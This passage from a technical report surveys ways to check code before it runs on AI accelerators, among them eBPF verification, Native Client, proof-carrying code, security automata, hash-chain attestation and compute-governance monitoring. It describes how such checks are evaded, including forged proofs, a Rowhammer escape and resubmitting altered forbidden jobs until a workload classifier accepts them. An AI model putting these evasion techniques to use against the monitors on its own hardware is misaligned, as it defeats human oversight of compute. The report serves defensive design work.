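Intel's Linux graphics driver, i915, reads commands before submitting them on some chips, unlike the company's NPU driver. Volkin (2013) wrote i915's command parser because the hardware's own screening of commands from ordinary applications was so strict that it ignored harmless commands some graphics features needed. The parser checks a batch of commands in software. If the batch passes, the driver submits it as privileged, and the hardware does not screen it.

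The parser checks that an application gains no undue privilege. It rejects commands reserved for the driver and commands that touch privileged memory. Commands that access hardware registers may use only registers on an allowlist. The parser permits other commands by default. Its tables contain only the commands that need attention, and it skips any other command whose length it can work out. A gate facing a determined attacker should instead reject unlisted commands by default, because this parser lets through a dangerous command if the table's author forgot to list it.

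The rest of the design is a good model for an NPU gate. The driver copies the batch, then checks and runs the copy. Wilson notes in *drm/i915/gem*, a later change to the parser, that user space cannot modify that copy.

The parser accepts a jump only if it lands within the same batch, either on itself or on the start of a command that the parser has already checked. Without this rule, an attacker could hide a forbidden command in the data of a harmless one and jump to it. The rule still allows a batch to loop forever, since termination isn't part of the property.

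For a few registers, only some values are safe. An application may write to these only with a command that contains the value. The parser rejects commands that would load the value from memory or another register because, as with the unknown stride, it can't determine the value in advance.

Its record is mixed. On a later generation of chips, Intel relied on the hardware to screen commands for the copy engine, which moves blocks of memory. But according to Red Hat's *CVE-2019-0155*, a local attacker could use the engine to reach privileged registers, corrupt memory and possibly gain higher privileges. Bloomfield (2018) extended the parser to that engine in *drm/i915*, and the driver now treats the engine as unusable without the parser.

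The extension had its own flaw, even though the checker's job was fairly simple. Hutchings (2019), in *drm/i915/cmdparser*, found that on 64-bit machines a wrong size calculation made the driver clear only the first half of its list of permitted jump targets between batches. An attacker could presumably get a target approved in one batch and use it to reach a hidden command in the next.

Wilson's change also made the check run later, after the driver had accepted the job. Another commit, *drm/i915*, reversed this, partly because the driver no longer had a simple way to report a failed check to the application. An NPU gate could likewise check in the background to hide some of the delay, but it would then need a way to cancel a job it had already accepted.

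### Shader validation in WebGPU

WebGPU is a standard that lets web pages run small GPU programs, called shaders, on a visitor's machine. The visitor usually has no reason to trust a shader's author, so the browser analyses every shader. Shaders arrive as source text in a language called WGSL, and the browser validates the text and translates it for the computer's graphics system.

The main property is that a shader touches only memory belonging to the web page. WGSL makes this manageable by omitting recursion and pointer arithmetic and giving every value a fixed type. Barriers, where threads wait for one another, may appear only where the browser can show that all the threads concerned arrive together. Array indices often depend on data, so browsers add run-time limits that force an index back into range. The standard also requires memory shared by a group of threads to start at zero, which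 prevents the kind of leftover data that LeftoverLocals exploited.

WebGPU doesn't require a proof that a shader terminates. If a shader runs too long, the system resets the GPU or the browser cuts off the page's access to it.

Chrome's security updates have repeatedly fixed memory errors in Dawn, its implementation of WebGPU. Dawn is a large C++ program, and a smaller checker would have fewer such bugs. The design itself also has a weakness, because the graphics driver compiles the shader again after the browser has checked it. Some driver compilers may assume that every loop ends and remove code on that basis, so Chrome's translator has had to add dummy code to loops in its output for Apple's graphics system. A gate that checked NPU programs before their final compilation would have the same sort of problem.

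### The eBPF verifier

The best-studied precedent is probably eBPF, which runs user-supplied programs inside the Linux kernel. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains that a verifier examines each program at load time and must establish that it is memory safe and terminates on all inputs. The verifier follows every path through the program, but abandons the analysis after a million instructions. For each register, it tracks the lowest and highest possible values and which bits are certain.

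Intervals keep the analysis quick, but they lose the relationships between values. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The program allows the second record at most 800 − u bytes, starting at byte u, so it can't overrun the buffer. But the verifier treats the start and the length as two separate numbers, each between 0 and 800. It adds the two maxima, gets 1600 and rejects a safe program.

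Refusing safe programs creates extra work for developers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that programmers made to safe programs in popular eBPF projects to satisfy the verifier. In 27 of these cases, they had to split a program into smaller ones. The developers of BMC, a system that speeds up a common cache, had to split one program into seven. Many programs pass only at one compiler optimisation level, because the verifier is designed for the kind of code that level produces. NPU compilers also rearrange code aggressively, so a similar verifier for NPU code could start refusing a model after a routine compiler update.

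The verifier has also admitted unsafe programs. A 2021 bug, CVE-2021-3490, made it compute wrong bounds for certain 32-bit operations, which an ordinary user could exploit to take control of the kernel. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool for finding such errors. Agni checks whether the verifier tracks values correctly by turning its C code into logical formulas. Its developers ran it on 16 kernel versions, and the kernel's maintainers now use it in their automated tests.

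Most Linux distributions have stopped letting unprivileged users load eBPF programs. eBPF is therefore weaker evidence that analysing code before loading it can keep out hostile programs than its wide use suggests.

### Native Client

Google's Native Client checked machine code. Bennet Yee and colleagues described it in 2009 as a way for websites to run compiled x86 programs in the Chrome browser. These programs are awkward to check because x86 instructions vary in length. The same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading, so a program that looks harmless may contain hidden instructions.

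Native Client removed the ambiguity by dictating the form of the code:

- No instruction could cross a 32-byte boundary.
- Before a jump to a calculated address, the program had to clear the address's lowest five bits, which forced the jump onto such a boundary.
- A program could not modify its own code.

The validator could then read the code once, reject forbidden instructions, and confirm that each remaining jump landed on an instruction it had seen. On 32-bit machines, a hardware feature called segmentation kept data accesses inside the program's own memory. A modified compiler produced code in the required form, but nobody had to trust it, because the validator would reject any code that was not in that form. The validator was fewer than 600 C statements long, and standard benchmark programs ran about 5% slower on average.

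Google held a public contest to attack Native Client in 2009, and the contestants found flaws. In 2012 Greg Morrisett and colleagues published RockSalt, a replacement validator with a machine-checked proof that the programs it accepts obey the rules. But in 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, both at Google, escaped from Native Client without finding any error in the validator. They used Rowhammer, an attack in which rapid, repeated memory accesses flip bits in neighbouring cells. The flipped bits changed code that the validator had already approved, turning a safe jump into an unsafe one. An NPU that keeps admitted programs in ordinary memory could be open to the same attack.

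Of the four systems, Native Client is the closest to what a gate for an NPU's programmable cores would need. An NPU designer can also choose the instruction set. Fixed-length instructions and separate memory for code would eliminate much of the validator's work.

### Proof-carrying code

A gate that uses a simple analysis refuses many safe programs, but a more sophisticated analysis is hard to trust. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) addresses this problem by having the producer of a program supply a proof that the program obeys the policy, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The gate works out from the code what the proof has to establish, then checks each step.

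The producer can be anonymous, and the proof can arrive over an insecure network. If someone alters the program on the way, the gate rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered program, in which case that program also obeys the policy.

Linux developers have tried this on eBPF. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed a set of kernel changes that keep the existing verifier and ask for a proof only when it gets stuck. Let P stand for everything known to be true when the program reaches the doubtful instruction, and C for the safety condition. The kernel writes down the formula

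P and not C,

which describes an unsafe execution. A solver outside the kernel then looks for a proof that the formula can never be true. In the 800-byte example, P is 0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and C is u + (800 − u) ≤ 800. The proof cancels u, finds that the second record always ends at byte 800, and derives a contradiction from the claim that it ends later. In full it takes 33 steps and 852 bytes, mostly to deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

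With such proofs, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had previously rejected. Proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. Users have to trust the checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code, but not the solver, which has more than 500,000.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in those 5,000 lines when they tried to formalise the checker. It did not verify some steps at all, so it accepted whatever conclusion the proof stated for them. One rule was correct for ordinary integers but ignored wraparound, which makes 64 × 2 equal −128 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. The rule could therefore derive a false comparison, and from it they built a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any formula. An attacker could attach this proof to an unsafe program, and in their tests a real kernel accepted forged proofs.

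The replacement checker, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula cannot be satisfied. The proof also rules out memory errors in Keel's C code and shows that its running time is bounded, so nobody can stall the kernel with an enormous certificate. About 98.6% of certificates take 12 to 13 microseconds with either checker, and for the rest Keel cuts the median from 110 microseconds to 55. At 10,000 launches a second, checks of 13 microseconds each would take up 13% of the time, which is tolerable even without stored verdicts.

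Keel comes close to meeting Anderson's third requirement for one component. This took more than 65,000 lines of proof connecting the C code to its specification, written with help from AI tools and checked by the proof assistant Lean. The proof doesn't cover the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the formula. If that part describes the program incorrectly, Keel will still check the proof correctly, but the proof will be about a formula that doesn't match the program.

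### Verified kernels, including those AI writes

AI systems now write many GPU kernels, and ordinary tests often miss their mistakes. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) audits a public collection of machine-written kernels that had passed their creators' tests, and finds 39.5% of them broken in ways that rounding can't explain. Several groups have responded by having language models also write proofs, which conventional software then checks.

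*ProofWright* (2025) was an early system of this kind. It verifies that kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language, are memory-safe and thread-safe and produce correct results. This adds about three minutes per kernel on average.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, went further by reasoning about floating-point numbers, which the hardware computes with. Rounding can break familiar rules of algebra, so a proof about real numbers can miss errors. They gave two models 30 tasks from a standard benchmark, chosen from those their translator could handle. The runs took about 14 hours with GPT-5.6 Terra and 9 hours with Claude Opus 5, or roughly 28 and 18 minutes per task, including the time to write the kernels.

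*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) verifies kernels at a lower level, including PTX, the intermediate language that Nvidia's tools compile CUDA into. One example is a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines that is missing a single barrier, so one thread can overwrite data that another is still reading. The kernel can pass every test on a given GPU because the accesses happen to occur in the right order, but the proof fails and identifies the two that conflict.

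The best models proved 10 of 12 simple kernels and all 5 more complex ones, including FlashAttention. LARK rejected all 42 kernels that the researchers had deliberately broken. Of ten kernels adapted from widely used software, it verified nine and found a data race in the other. The race was harmless because the program discarded the affected value, but LARK rejects harmless races too. Nine of these ten kernels had first been changed slightly in meaning, for example by treating a 64-bit index as 32 bits, and each proof applies to the changed kernel. A gate couldn't allow such changes, because the wraparound attack on the tile depends on the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit indices.

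Two other systems from November 2026 deal with heavily optimised code. *KernelArmor* (2026) checks bounds, alignment and permission to access memory, and adds safety contracts for calls to Nvidia's libraries. *SentryWard* (2026) handles kernels in which some groups of threads fetch data while others compute.

| System | Code checked | Memory bounds | Data races | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
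| *ProofWright* | CUDA | yes | yes | yes, over integers or real numbers |
| Browne and colleagues | CUDA | yes | yes | yes, over floating-point numbers |
| Zhang and colleagues | PTX, CUDA, HIP (AMD) | no | yes | yes, with exact arithmetic |
| *KernelArmor* | CUDA | yes | yes | outside its scope |
| *SentryWard* | specialised GPU kernels | checks when memory may be reused | yes | yes, against a reference version |

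The column on memory bounds matters most for a gate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the right answer is written to the right place, but their model of memory has no limits, and they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover writes elsewhere. A kernel could multiply the matrices correctly, write a second copy of the weights to another address, and still qualify for a certificate. That's reasonable for a tool meant to catch mistakes, but a gate has to be designed for malicious code. It can often let wrong answers through, because they mainly hurt whoever submitted the job.

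Finding the proof takes the most computation in these methods, and the producer can do it in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 read an average of 107 million tokens per kernel for the five complex kernels. Rechecking the finished proof needs no AI, so the approach fits Necula's division of labour. Nobody has yet shown it working at the point where an accelerator admits code, where the checker would have to be small and quick.

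There is much less work on NPUs. *AccelSync* (2026) addresses synchronisation in accelerator pipelines and cites a project for writing memory-safe kernels for Huawei's Ascend NPUs in Rust. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a survey by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, found that research had concentrated on GPUs and paid little attention to TPUs and newer designs. NPUs should be easier to analyse in some respects, because so much of their work consists of descriptors and fixed schedules, but someone still has to write an exact model of each chip.

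### Checking the code that actually runs

A proof about CUDA or PTX code does not cover the machine code that Nvidia's compiler produces from it, so a compiler bug can undo the guarantee. Bryngelson's six miscompiled programs on Apple's engine show that such bugs occur on NPUs. The eBPF verifier has the same gap because Linux translates the bytecode into machine code after checking it, which makes the translator part of the trusted computing base.

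A hostile user can skip the compiler. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) describes how a single engineer, directing AI coding agents, built a complete substitute for Nvidia's compiler and libraries on one of the company's small AI computers. Nvidia doesn't document the machine code, so Stapleton worked it out by studying the output of Nvidia's compiler on small test programs, reading open-source drivers, and experimenting on the chip. The first kernel ran on 26 September 2026. By 21 October the system was running a 35-billion-parameter language model with no CUDA libraries loaded.

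A safety check in Nvidia's compiler would not have covered any of this code. Stapleton's programs still pass through Nvidia's open kernel module, which he is working to replace, and they depend on Nvidia's firmware, which he can't replace because the chip verifies its signature. A check in that firmware would be much harder to avoid than one in the compiler.

One remedy is a verified compiler, which comes with a proof that the compiled code behaves like the source code. CompCert, a C compiler, has had such a proof since the 2000s. The gate would still need evidence, such as a signature, that a binary came from that compiler, and each NPU would need its own verified compiler.

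The other remedy is to check the final machine code, as Native Client did. Compilation normally discards much of the information that makes a program easy to verify, such as array sizes and loop limits. *VEP* (2025) shows how to keep it. The programmer annotates an eBPF program in C, and a tool verifies it. The compiler then translates the annotations along with the code, and a small checker verifies the resulting bytecode. If the compiler makes a mistake, the final check should fail, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. An NPU compiler could likewise attach the bounds of each buffer and loop to its machine code, and the gate would only have to confirm them.

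## Checking the order in which instructions run

In a composition attack, an attacker steals data through a sequence of individually permitted instructions, such as loading decrypted weights and then copying them to the host. Checking each instruction separately will not stop this, so the gate has to record the instructions it has released and check the next one against that record.

### Security automata

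Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gave this kind of record a mathematical form. A security automaton has a set of states Q, some of which are initial states, a set of events I, and a transition function

δ : Q × I → 2^Q,

which gives the states that may follow each combination of state and event. When a program is about to take a step, the monitor treats the step as an event and looks for a transition. If one exists, the step runs and the automaton moves to its new state. If none exists, the monitor halts the program before the step takes effect. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. It needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

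Take an NPU with a single working buffer and an encryption engine that never reveals its key. The policy forbids exporting unencrypted data derived from a secret. Four events matter, and the automaton starts in the state "clean":

| State | LOAD_SECRET | COMPUTE | ENCRYPT | EXPORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | secret | clean | clean | clean |
| secret | secret | secret | clean | refuse |

The sequence LOAD_SECRET, COMPUTE, ENCRYPT, EXPORT takes the automaton through the states "secret", "secret", "clean" and "clean", so the gate accepts it. In the sequence LOAD_SECRET, COMPUTE, EXPORT, the automaton is still in the state "secret" when it reaches EXPORT. The table has no transition for EXPORT from that state, so the gate halts the job before the copy starts.

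COMPUTE never changes the state in this automaton. Schneider points out that a monitor can skip such events, so this gate could ignore the arithmetic and examine only loads, encryption and exports. But an attacker who corrupts the component that decides what to skip can then hide events from the automaton.

The two-state version fails on real chips because they have more than one buffer. Encryption often writes its output to a new block and leaves the original in place. The automaton would then return to "clean" with the secret still in the scratchpad, and the next EXPORT could export it. The events must therefore include their operands, and the automaton needs a label for every block. A 2 MB scratchpad divided into 64 KB blocks has 32 of them. With one bit per block, the automaton has 2³² states but needs only four bytes of storage. It must also track COMPUTE, whose output is secret if any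 of its inputs is. Buffers in main memory need labels as well.

Defining the events is harder than building the automaton. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if "send" includes every way of sending one. On an NPU, EXPORT would have to include copies to host memory, transfers to other chips and writes to any register that the host can read. ENCRYPT would have to mean encryption with an approved key, because an attacker could otherwise encrypt the weights with their own key. This automaton would miss the timing channel that Bryngelson measured on Apple's engine, because that channel involves no export.

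### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch and halt a program can enforce only safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. The proof assumes that the monitor sees only the current run and has no information about other possible runs. The monitor also can't look ahead, so it must stop a program whenever ending at that point would violate the policy, even if later steps would have corrected the violation. Finally, it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

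"No unencrypted export of secret data" fits this description, but "Every job eventually finishes" does not, because a job that is unfinished at any given moment might still finish later.

Some safety properties are also unenforceable. For example, a monitor can't guarantee that "no user waits more than a second for the NPU", because it can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. On an NPU, a monitor can only observe the passage of time. The same is true of a DMA transfer already under way if the gate can't abort it.

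Secrecy isn't a safety property, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, which a single run doesn't show. The automaton above enforces a substitute that is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It blocks the export of a secret multiplied by zero, which reveals nothing. It also permits a kernel that exports a public block when a secret bit is 1 and does nothing when the bit is 0, so the host can read the bit from whether the export happens. A job with a fixed sequence of steps can't leak in this way.

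More powerful monitors can do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while pretending to the program that they have run, then release them once the series turns out to be legal. They proved that this enforces every reasonable "infinite renewal" property, where an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. (A reasonable property here is one that permits doing nothing and lets the monitor decide whether any finite run is valid.)

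Edit automata can enforce every safety property and some others, such as the rule that any program that acts must eventually write an audit record. A monitor that can only halt programs has to stop the first action, because no record exists yet. An edit automaton can hold the action back until the program writes the record. An NPU gate could do the same by keeping results in a staging buffer until the log entry exists. It could also insert a missing ENCRYPT before an EXPORT, although the recipient would then need the key.

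Holding actions back fails when something outside the monitor has to respond to them. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply determines whether sending it was allowed. A similar problem arises with a language model if the host chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from the NPU's output and sends it back for the next step. The gate can delay the finished answer to a user, but withholding the output for the first token stops the job.

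### Order inside a kernel

Approved code can also run in an unapproved order. When a kernel calls a function, it may store the return address in memory, where a buffer overflow can replace it with one an attacker chose. Researchers have demonstrated this on Nvidia GPUs. The kernel's bytes don't change, so its hash and signature remain valid. The usual defence is control-flow integrity, which checks that each jump or return goes to a permitted address.

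*WarpGuard* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) checks the order in which instructions run in machine code for Nvidia GPUs. At each protected call, the system records the expected return address with a keyed code that an attacker can't forge. Before the program returns, the system compares the actual return address with the recorded one and halts the kernel if they differ. For jumps whose destination the program calculates, WarpGuard derives a list of legal destinations from the binary. If it can't derive the list, it reports the jump as unsupported, and a strict operator can refuse the whole program.

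Across 77 binaries, the system classified 51,621 places where control can move, including 1,343 returns and 160 calculated jumps or calls. It made 52.2 million checks during the test runs and stopped the attacks that reached a protected place. But 45 of its lists of legal destinations have more than one entry, and an attacker can still replace one destination with another from the same list.

The broadest version added 800% to 928% to running time. Nearly all of that came from the tool that inserts checks into running code, while each step of the check itself added less than 1.3%. Checks built into an NPU's programmable cores might therefore add little running time. Fixed-function units don't need them, since descriptors have no returns or branches.

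Santos-Grueiro assumes that the kernel's author is honest but made mistakes, and that the host is trustworthy. Control-flow integrity does little against a hostile author, who can write a bad order into the program.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system with the same name, developed mainly at Nvidia, that also covers the order of whole kernels. In one of the paper's scenarios, an attacker makes a robot run a genuine, approved model that is wrong for the task and reports no obstacle for most inputs. In another, the attacker changes how many threads a genuine kernel starts with. To counter such attacks, each place in the host program that launches a kernel has a rule listing the permitted kernel hashes and launch dimensions.

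The prototype detected a hijacked return in a test. For launches, it only records what happened, and a person must compare the record with the rules. Its hash covers each instruction's position and opcode but, as described, not its operands, so a kernel with a changed address might pass. Tracing only function calls on the GPU made eight AI models run 1.9 to 6.9 times slower.

### The hash chain

Lindenmeier and colleagues' system is a form of attestation, in which a device reports what it ran and another party decides how to respond. A full list of executed instructions would be too long to send, so *C-FLAT* (2016), which introduced this kind of attestation for small embedded devices, shortens the report with a cumulative hash.

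An NPU could use the same construction. The aim is a record of fixed size that changes if anyone alters, removes or reorders a step. Hashing each step separately and adding up the results would lose the order, and hashing the whole list at the end would mean storing it. The device can instead fold each step into the previous result:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ instruction_i ‖ operands_i),

where ‖ means joining the data end to end and h_0 is a fixed starting value. With SHA-256, the device stores only 32 bytes however long the job runs. At the end it signs h_n together with the number of steps n, its own identity and a nonce from the verifier.

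The last value fixes the whole sequence. If two sequences of n steps give the same h_n, the inputs to the final hash were identical, unless somebody has found a collision in the hash function. So the last instruction, its operands and h_{n−1} all match. The same argument applies to step n − 1, and so on back to the start. The fields need fixed lengths or length markers. Otherwise instruction 1 with operand 23 and instruction 12 with operand 3 would both enter the hash as 123.

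*LO-FAT* (2017) presents hardware that receives and hashes every control-flow event from a processor, so malicious software can't leave events out. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) presents a secure accelerator design that includes a signed hash of executed instructions and operands.

The chain alone does not stop any instruction from running. If an NPU runs LOAD_SECRET, COMPUTE, EXPORT, it produces a valid h_3, and the owner can use the signature to confirm that the secret was exported, but only after it has left.

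To prevent the export, the gate needs an approved chain a_1, …, a_n, which the approver computes in advance from the permitted sequence. Before releasing step i, the gate computes h_i and compares it with a_i. If the approved third step is ENCRYPT and the program submits EXPORT instead, h_3 will not match a_3 and the gate will block the step.

For the matrix multiplication with 208 descriptors, the approved chain is 208 × 32 = 6,656 bytes. A gate that stored only a_208 would detect a wrong first step only after 207 steps had run. If the policy concerns only what leaves the chip, a compromise is to compare the chain just before each of the sixteen copies out, but other hardware would then have to stop the unchecked steps from doing damage in the meantime. The chain is useful when the host supplies work piece by piece. If the gate receives the entire program before any of it runs, one hash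 of the whole file works just as well.

Branches are a serious difficulty because a program with 20 independent two-way branches has 2²⁰ possible paths, and so about a million valid final values. *OAT* (2018) avoids this by recording branches and calculated jumps in a list and hashing only the returns, so that a verifier can retrace the path. Lindenmeier and colleagues rejected a single hash for GPUs partly because nobody can precompute the valid values for arbitrary inputs. They also found that hashing took too much of the GPU's time, and a single value can't show where a run went wrong. An automaton handles branches better because many paths lead to the same state. The two-state example ends in either the clean or the secret state after any of the million paths.

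### Declaring the computation

Whoever approves a chain or writes an automaton has to know what the job is supposed to do. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, a report on the flexHEG proposal, suggest that developers declare this as a compute graph, which consists of basic operations, such as matrix multiplications and transfers, and the blocks of data they act on. A separate "guarantee processor" would check the graph against the rules and the accelerator's work against the graph. The report is a design study, and they have not built the system.

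In a **static declaration**, the developer describes the whole computation beforehand. The guarantee processor can reject a forbidden job before it starts, and can confirm that each step of a permitted job matches the declaration. This suits a conventional neural network, which performs the same operations whatever its input.

It doesn't suit a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, the experts. If a layer uses 8 of 256 experts per token, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible choices for a single token, and the right one depends on data that doesn't exist until the model runs. Large models increasingly work like this. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend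 NPUs. This model also uses sparse attention, which selects the earlier parts of the text to use as the model runs.

In a **dynamic declaration**, the developer declares each operation as it happens. The log records what the accelerator did, so nobody has to predict branches and Rice's theorem is no obstacle. But in Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor checks the log periodically, after the operations have run. A gate would have to check each declaration, for example with an automaton, before releasing the operation.

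The two kinds could be combined for a mixture-of-experts model. The experts in a layer normally run the same code with different weights. The developer could declare that code in advance and leave the choice of expert as a blank with 256 permitted values, much as in a signed template. The gate would check the value when the router supplies it.

The third option is a **restricted framework**, the only software through which developers can reach the hardware. It might offer no function for loops that depend on data, or require developers to state the number of layers before anything runs. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch, but warn that it could contain vulnerabilities because its developers didn't write it for security. Developers must also have no way to bypass the framework. Stapleton's replacement for Nvidia's compiler and libraries shows that a restriction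 in ordinary host software binds only people who use that software.

#### Checking a result by recomputing part of it

A declaration can be false, so the guarantee processor needs to check it. If the processor can observe the instructions that reach the accelerator, and the accelerator follows them faithfully, the processor can compare those instructions with the declaration. Otherwise, Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor recompute a randomly chosen part of each result.

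For the product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, recomputing one entry takes 1,024 multiply-accumulate operations. A hundred entries take about 100,000, or 0.01% of the whole job. If a fraction f of the entries is wrong, the chance that r random checks miss all of them is about

(1 − f)^r.

If 5% of a million entries are wrong, 100 random checks have a 0.6% chance of missing every wrong entry. But if only one entry is wrong, the checks will find it about once in 10,000 attempts.

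A method by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds is much better at finding isolated errors. To check a claimed product C = AB, it picks a random vector x of zeros and ones and tests whether A(Bx) equals Cx. Each test takes about 0.3% as much computation as the full multiplication and catches any wrong product at least half the time. Ten tests take about 3% and miss an error less than once in a thousand. These figures assume exact integer arithmetic. Floating-point results vary slightly with the order of the additions, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could hide changes within that tolerance.

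Neither method rules out extra work. An accelerator could return the declared product correctly and also run something undeclared, if it had the time.

### How many kernels a second?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about 10 kernels a second and that each takes 1 KB to describe. That gives 10 KB a second per accelerator, and for 100,000 accelerators working on one job,

100,000 × 10 × 1 KB = 1 GB per second.

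They conclude that a single device could not keep the whole graph of a large job. Measurements support this but suggest that the kernel rate is far too low.

The best evidence from large-scale training comes from *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitoring system that Tencent ran for over six months on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. Each GPU produced between 10,000 and 100,000 kernel events a minute, or about 170 to 1,700 a second. The figures for Ascend NPUs are higher. *SLAI T-Rex* reports 206,503 compute kernels in one profiled training step, over roughly 40 seconds of computing time summed across devices, or about 5,000 a second. Including communication time would roughly halve that rate. One benchmark in Lindenmeier and colleagues' tests launched 7,901 kernels in 0.56 seconds, or about 14,000 a second.

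| Source | Workload | Kernels per second | At 1 KB each on 100,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | estimate | 10 | 1 GB/s |
| Zhou and colleagues | training on GPUs | 170–1,700 | 17–170 GB/s |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | training on NPUs | about 5,000 while computing | about 500 GB/s |
| Lindenmeier and colleagues | benchmark on a small GPU | about 14,000 | about 1,400 GB/s |

The last row comes from a short scientific benchmark that nobody would run on 100,000 devices, so it is only evidence of how frequent launches can be.

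Text generation also requires a launch rate far above the estimate. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) counts about 283 launches per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At 10 launches a second, one token would take about 28 seconds.

The estimate of 1 KB may instead be too high. Zhou and colleagues' raw traces take about 60 bytes per event, which would reduce the total for 100,000 GPUs to between 1 and 10 GB a second. Those traces contain names and times but no operands, so a usable declaration would be larger, but it would compress well because training repeats the same layers. *Flare* (2025) reports that a full profile of one training step on 512 GPUs shrank from 5.5 GB to 451 MB.

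Kernels are also a poor unit for such estimates because a compiler can change how many there are. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) compares two ways of generating a token. A conventional system makes 65 to 141 launches for multiplications and another 111 to 239 for small operations. The alternative merges all of these into one kernel, launched once. A gate would then receive one declaration per token, but either that declaration would have to describe hundreds of operations or the gate would have to accept the kernel's internal order unchecked.

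Even the higher rates are manageable for a gate on one chip. Five thousand 1 KB descriptions per second come to 5 MB per second, and hashing them at the 2 GB per second assumed earlier takes 2.5 milliseconds of every second. The volume becomes a problem when someone wants to examine the descriptions from all the chips together.

### Jobs spread over many chips

Suppose chip 1 runs LOAD_SECRET, COMPUTE and SEND, passing its result to chip 2, which runs RECEIVE and EXPORT. The automaton on chip 2 has no record that chip 1 loaded a secret, so it allows the export. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a review of the field, gives a similar example with a door lock and its controller. An attacker who takes over the controller can use it to send the lock a command to open. The lock's own record looks normal because the lock executed the command correctly.

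Schneider's theory permits a separate automaton on each machine when all the events that matter to a policy happen on that machine. The simplest fix for secrets that move between chips is to treat SEND as a kind of EXPORT and refuse it unless the data is encrypted. The receiving chip must then treat the decrypted data as secret. If some transfers carry public data and others carry secrets, each needs a label that the host can't alter. Petrie and Aarne's design could accommodate these labels, since its interlocks would authenticate traffic between accelerators. Their method of counting the operations in a training run similarly sends running totals along with the data.

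Labels don't help with some policies, such as a rule against training a certain kind of model on more than 1,000 chips. In such a training run, each chip performs ordinary matrix multiplications on its share of the numbers and exchanges results with its neighbours. A small permitted job could produce the same sequence of instructions on a single chip, so a gate that examines only its own chip has no basis for blocking the larger run. Enforcing the rule requires a component that combines information from all the chips.

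Summarizing kernel events makes them practical to monitor. Zhou and colleagues compress each GPU's events from about 10 MB per training step to 2.7 KB of statistics, which is enough to find one slow GPU among thousands. But the statistics don't preserve the order of the kernels or their operands, so a gate can't use them to check whether data was exported before or after encryption.

### Recognising a workload by its pattern

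Petrie and Aarne also consider checking jobs that nobody has declared. A classifier would guess what a job is from signs such as power and memory use, the number of accelerators and the traffic between them. Developers would not have to change their software or reveal it to an outsider.

Such a classifier makes mistakes because different jobs can leave similar traces. Reinforcement learning, for example, spends much of its time generating text, which looks like serving customers. A strict threshold stops some legitimate services, while a lenient one lets some training through. Petrie and Aarne give no error rates and call for a dataset of permitted and forbidden workloads to measure them.

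Even a good classifier would be hard to use as a gate. Suppose a cluster runs 100,000 jobs a day, of which 10 are forbidden, and the classifier catches 99% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 1,010 jobs a day, only about 10 of them forbidden, and a gate that fails closed would stop them all. The developer of a wrongly stopped job might have to reveal confidential work to get it running again, though Petrie and Aarne suggest that a small harmless example that triggers the same mistake could be enough.

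False negatives are worse when someone is trying to cause them. An owner who doesn't mind being caught can alter a forbidden job and resubmit it until the classifier accepts it. The alterations may slow the job, which is some deterrent.

Avoiding detection is harder for an owner, especially if the classifier's details are secret. Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep them secret from a state, and a treaty might require them to be public. They suggest keeping the usage logs and later running improved classifiers over them, which could catch an owner who fooled the earlier classifier. A language model on local hardware could possibly read the kernel records as part of this later check.

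## Limiting what admitted code can touch

A gate has to recognise a harmful program before it runs. For some harms, a designer can avoid that problem by building hardware on which no sequence of instructions can cause them. This approach, called confinement, is an alternative to the gate, because a perfectly confined chip would need fewer admission checks or none. It also limits the damage if the gate admits a harmful program.

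### An instruction set that cannot reveal a secret

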